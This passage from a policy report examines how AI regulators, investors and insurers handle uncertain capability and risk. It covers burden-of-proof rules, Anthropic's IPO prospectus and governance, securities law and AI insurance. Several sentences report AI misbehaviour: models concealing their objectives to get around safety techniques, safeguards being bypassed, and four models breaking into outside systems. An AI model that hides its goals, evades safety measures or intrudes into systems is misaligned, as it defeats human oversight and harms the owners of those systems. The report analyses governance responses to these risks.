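Suppose one law requires the developer to show that the chance of danger is below 1%, and another lets a regulator block a model only if the chance is above 50%. In the hypothetical test from earlier in this report, the chance is 10% before the test, 0.7% if the model fails, and 35% if it passes. A model that fails would therefore meet the first law's requirement, while one that passes would not. Under the second law, the regulator couldn't block the model in either case.

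| Evidence | Chance of danger | Developer must show safety | Regulator must show danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good test, model fails | 0.7% | Release | Release |
| Good test, model passes | 35% | Block | Release |
| Saturated test | 10% | Block | Release |

About 73% of models would fail the good test, and the developer could release those models under the first law. With the saturated test it could release none, although nine in ten would be safe. Under the second law it could release every model with either test, including the dangerous tenth. When measurement is weak, the first law therefore blocks every release and the second allows every release, regardless of what legislators intended.

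Officials rarely enforce a ban on everything. They are more likely to lower the standard of proof until some models pass, perhaps by accepting a staff survey instead of a measurement. Large companies would be best at producing the paperwork, and any company could still let its own staff use a blocked model, so some of the danger would remain. The advantage of this law is that it rewards the developer, which has the model and the money, for inventing better tests.

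If the regulator must show that a model is dangerous, the developer has an incentive to look less closely, because any test it runs might produce evidence against it. Regulators can counter this only with strong rights to documents and access, and even then they will usually be a model or two behind. The advantage of such a law is that useful products can reach people without first being proven safe, which nobody knows how to do.

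The severity of the possible harm should influence which default regulators choose. Delay always has drawbacks, but a model that might write insulting emails doesn't justify the same default as one that might help make a virus. For catastrophic risks, the case for placing the burden of proof on developers is strong in principle, but this is hard to do for every new model because so few could pass the test if it were applied honestly.

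A shifting burden of proof is more workable. The regulator must first give a specific reason for concern, such as a break-in during testing, a jump in ability or a failed safeguard. The developer must then answer that concern before it continues. Neither side has to prove a general claim about safety, and an incident or a failed safeguard can start the process even when benchmarks show no problem. This approach relies heavily on monitoring, though, because the regulator cannot start the process until someone notices a warning sign.

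### Discretion and its safeguards

Someone still has to decide whether a concern is specific enough and whether the answer is good enough. The useful evidence is a mixture of incident records, interviews, trends and partial tests, and it changes every few months, so expert judgment suits it better than a fixed formula, though a formula would be more predictable. Experts can give weight to a finding that the law's drafters did not foresee. METR did something similar when it found the survey inadequate but accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 on other grounds.

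The same freedom lets officials treat similar companies differently. They may react to whichever model was last in the news, or use a safety power against a company the government dislikes. If officials cite only national security to explain a decision, other developers learn little about what to avoid, and the public can't tell whether the decision was careful or political.

The slower danger is capture, in which officials come to see a problem as the industry does. Officials depend on developers for information and often for their next job. Capture can happen without corruption, because an official who hears only the company's explanation of a strange result is likely to find it convincing.

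Written reasons are the easiest safeguard to adopt. A regulator can state which evidence it relied on, how likely it thinks the harm is and what would change its mind, and put secret details in a confidential annex. If it decides a later case differently, anyone can point to those reasons and ask why.

Panels of independent experts help with both problems. The AI Act has a scientific panel that can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, including one below the compute threshold. Panel members should disclose their ties to developers and record dissent. A regulator could estimate how arbitrary its decisions are by giving the same ten case files to two panels that don't confer. If the panels disagree on four, the outcome in such cases depends a good deal on who serves on the panel.

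Companies also need a way to appeal. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Judges are poorly placed to decide whether a model could help make a weapon, but they can check whether officials considered the main evidence, explained their decision and followed their own procedure.

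Ordinary appeals are too slow for products that companies replace every few months. If an appeal takes two years, the model will probably be obsolete before the court rules, whether the developer is waiting to sell it or the regulator is waiting to restrict it. An urgent order could take effect at once and expire after, say, 30 days unless an independent panel or a judge renewed it. The regulator would then have to give its reasons while the decision still mattered.

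## How investors and insurers judge capability and risk

Investors in a frontier developer are paying for its future profits, so they need to estimate how much customers will pay for its models, what safeguards will cost, how long a safety problem might delay a release, and what the company might owe if a model causes harm. Delays are expensive because models go out of date quickly. Suppose a model would earn $8 billion in the year before its successor replaces it. If its launch slips by three months and the successor still arrives on time, the company loses about $2 billion. Investors in OpenAI had to consider such a delay when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

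Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, offering 980 million shares at $83 each in what the Associated Press called the largest initial public offering on record. Its closing price that day valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, even though nobody could precisely measure the abilities investors were pricing.

### Sales, trials and expert calls

When the leading models all get similar benchmark scores, investors can look at what customers buy, although sales also depend on factors other than capability. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered this disappointing by the company's standards. He linked it to a period in which Anthropic's models had lost ground to competitors in practical use, but also mentioned customers' concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal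 dip. A shortage of computing power can also limit sales of a model that customers want, and Anthropic admits that it has underestimated its computing needs in the past.

Customers' own trials are more direct. A bank can give two models the same kinds of software faults and count how many fixes its engineers accept. The bank can choose faults that current models often fail to fix, so that scores don't bunch near the maximum. But most trials are small. If engineers accept 70% of one model's fixes and 64% of the other's, on 200 faults each, the 95% margin of error on the six-point gap is about nine points.

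Investors also pay research firms to arrange calls with customers and former employees. As with Anthropic's staff surveys, the people consulted may all make the same mistake. If an insider shares confidential test results on a call, trading on them can be a crime.

Until Anthropic published its prospectus in October, outsiders had few formal statements from the company. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 regulatory filings made between 1 January and 17 July 2026 that named Anthropic, all by other organisations. The research firm PitchBook (2026) scored the company's governance at 8.0 before the prospectus came out, but thought the prospectus could move that score anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5. One unknown was whether the founders would keep control.

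### Why good news for sales can be bad news for safety

A fact that raises an investor's estimate of revenue can also raise a regulator's estimate of danger.

| Finding | Effect on expected revenue | Effect on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| A model can work unsupervised for a week | Up, because it can do more paid work | Up, because it can carry out longer attacks |
| AI doubles the pace of a company's research | Up, unless competitors keep pace | Up, because there is less time to build safeguards |
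| Running a model becomes much cheaper | Usually up, as more people can afford it | Up, as more attackers can afford it |
| A model refuses more biology questions | Down, if researchers switch to a competitor | Down, if the refusals stop real misuse |

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is an example of the second row. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to competitors if it failed. Anthropic's case to shareholders therefore includes the same development that its threshold for automated research is meant to catch.

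Estimates of a model's commercial value and of its risk can also change independently. A model can sell badly because it is slow or irritating to use and still help someone break into a network. An investor may be right to conclude from weak sales that a model is commercially poor, but those sales are little evidence of whether it is safe.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus contains 69,800 words on risk, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic said its safeguards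 were incomplete and that people had already bypassed some of them.

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The company added that models might work too fast for human reviewers to keep up.

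Readers disagree about how candid Anthropic's prospectus is. Mills called its warnings some of the most extreme in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and had mentioned existential risk only briefly. Both views are reasonable, because the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with the 10–25% chance of AI destroying humanity that Nolan attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

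The length of the risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence of how likely each harm is. Shareholders often sue over a risk a company left out and hardly ever over one it exaggerated, so lawyers have good reason to include everything. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic discusses harm to the public only as a risk to Anthropic. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm its products could do to everyone else.

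### The Trust and the founders' share

Some of Anthropic's commitments may reduce its profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company's directors have a duty to balance profit against its public purpose. Before the filing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Anthropic has already put sales at risk by refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It warned investors that the resulting dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or consider other suppliers.

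The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep Anthropic's directors to the company's wider purpose. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the company says the Trust can generally elect a majority of the board. The details make that majority less secure, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). The Trust directly elects three of the seven directors, and shareholders elect three in a vote that the founders control. The Trust nominates the seventh, but it cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. In a serious dispute between the Trust and the founders, the deciding vote would therefore belong to someone both had accepted.

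The founders' power comes from a single share with 50.1% of the ordinary votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's statement that members of the public who buy shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. If most of the founders can't agree, however, their share follows the split in the public's votes. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

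### When a claim about AI breaks securities law

In the United States, a false or misleading statement to investors is unlawful only if it is material. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important and think it significantly changed the "total mix" of information. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the court said that judges should weigh the probability of an uncertain event against the size of its effect. A 1% chance of an incident that would halve the value of a $1 trillion company has an expected loss of $5 billion. The law sets no threshold at which such a risk becomes material. Because the test concerns what matters to investors, a danger to the public counts mainly through its effect on the company.

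Many statements about AI are too vague to be unlawful. Courts usually treat a phrase such as "world-leading AI" as sales talk that no sensible investor would rely on. A specific claim that the company's own records contradict is much riskier. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, brought a case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-taking, but the vast majority of orders needed human help. The SEC ordered it to stop making such claims but imposed no fine.

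"We believe the risk is low" is harder to classify because it is an opinion. Under *Omnicare* (2015), an honest opinion in a prospectus is not unlawful merely because it proves wrong. A company can still be liable if it left out facts about how it formed the opinion and the omission would mislead investors. Anthropic's public risk report in August left out its internal view that AI might already have doubled the pace of its research. If a prospectus left out the same view, a buyer whose shares later fell could argue that *Omnicare* covers the omission. Anthropic did warn prospective shareholders that it might soon meet its threshold.

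A company can also mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to disclose in its prospectus that four of its models had broken into outside systems. Buyers who sue over a prospectus don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, but for most later statements they must prove intent or recklessness. According to The State of AI, a news site, Anthropic had been able to talk about existential risk for five years with little consequence, and the prospectus exposed it to legal liability for similar warnings.

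### A contract that depended on an expert panel

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft signed an agreement that made large payments depend on a judgement about capability. OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once an independent expert panel verified OpenAI's declaration that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at the same point or in 2030, whichever came first. The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel or what test it would apply.

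OpenAI had a financial interest in a verdict that it had achieved AGI, while Microsoft had an interest in the opposite verdict. If OpenAI earned $40 billion a year and paid Microsoft a fifth of that, a year's disagreement over the verdict would be worth $8 billion. With that much at stake, each side would have disputed every ambiguous test result. An earlier definition avoided this problem. The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had agreed to treat AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants could check that figure, but it measures commercial success rather than ability.

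The panel arrangement lasted about six months. The companies confirmed in February 2026 that the process was unchanged, but on 27 April they replaced it. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* describes payments that run through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took this wording to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Both companies can plan around an end date and a cap, though these are crude substitutes for a judgement about AGI.

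### How insurers price AI without loss records

An insurer normally sets a premium by estimating the average claim from past losses and adding a margin for expenses and profit. For harm caused by AI agents, it has few past losses to use. Suppose a policy pays up to $50 million and the insurer thinks the yearly chance of a full claim is between 0.1% and 2%. The expected claim is then between $50,000 and $1 million. If 60% of premiums go to claims, the right premium could be anywhere from about $83,000 to $1.7 million.

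Many insurers have responded by excluding the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for business liability policies in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It applies to any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI.

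Other insurers sell cover with narrow terms. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, tests a customer's AI tool at the outset and covers losses if the tool's performance later drops well below that level. The insurer needs to know only whether the tool has become worse at its job, not its maximum ability. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, offers up to $50 million of cover for AI agents and links the cover to an audit against its own safety standard.

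Capping each policy doesn't protect an insurer if many customers use the same model. Take 1,000 policies of $1 million, each with a 1% chance of a full claim in a year. The expected total is $10 million either way:

| | If failures are independent | If one flaw hits every customer |
|---|---|---|
| Typical year | About 10 claims | No claims |
| Year as bad as 1 in 200 | About $19 million | $1 billion |

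European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to cover their losses in a 1-in-200 year, and an insurer would need about fifty times as much in the second case. Anthropic warned investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to pay for a catastrophe.

### Whether investors restrain risk

Shareholders can lose only what they put in. If a model caused $10 trillion of damage and bankrupted a company worth $1.75 trillion, the company's owners would bear at most 17.5% of the loss and other people would bear the rest. Investors therefore have a reason to accept gambles that are bad for society, especially when a developer that slows down may lose customers to competitors. Much smaller events can also hurt people with no stake in a developer. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the cryptography announcement in December, according to the news site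 Bloomingbit.

The incentive is different for someone who owns a little of everything. Suppose a risky release would raise a developer's value by 10% but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that cuts the value of all other companies by 40%. An investor with all their money in the developer gains 10% in return for a 1% chance of losing everything. An index fund with 3% of its money in the developer gains 0.3%, but its expected loss on its other holdings is larger:

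0.01 × 0.97 × 0.40 = 0.39%

On financial grounds alone, the fund should oppose the release. But at Anthropic it would almost always be outvoted, and Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting shares.

Liability restrains developers more strongly when they could afford to pay for the harm. A company worth more than $1 trillion has a great deal to lose from a $20 billion judgment, and victims know it can pay. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects misbehaving models to affect investors through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust. These effects can arise long before any catastrophe. But victims must prove that a particular model caused the harm, which would be difficult if an attacker had used several.

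Insurers can also require precautions. In the nineteenth century, Hartford Steam Boiler inspected the boilers it insured, and an AI insurer could require activity logs, limits on what an agent may do, or an outside audit. These requirements would probably prevent many ordinary failures. But an insurer that owes at most $50 million has no financial stake in the part of a loss above that amount, and an insurer that excludes AI from its policies has no reason to inspect it.

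Investors have most influence when a company needs their money. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering, so it could probably have ignored a few unhappy shareholders. It had also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing. If its revenue falls short and it has to raise more money, lenders and large investors could make an independent audit a condition of the deal without a shareholder vote.
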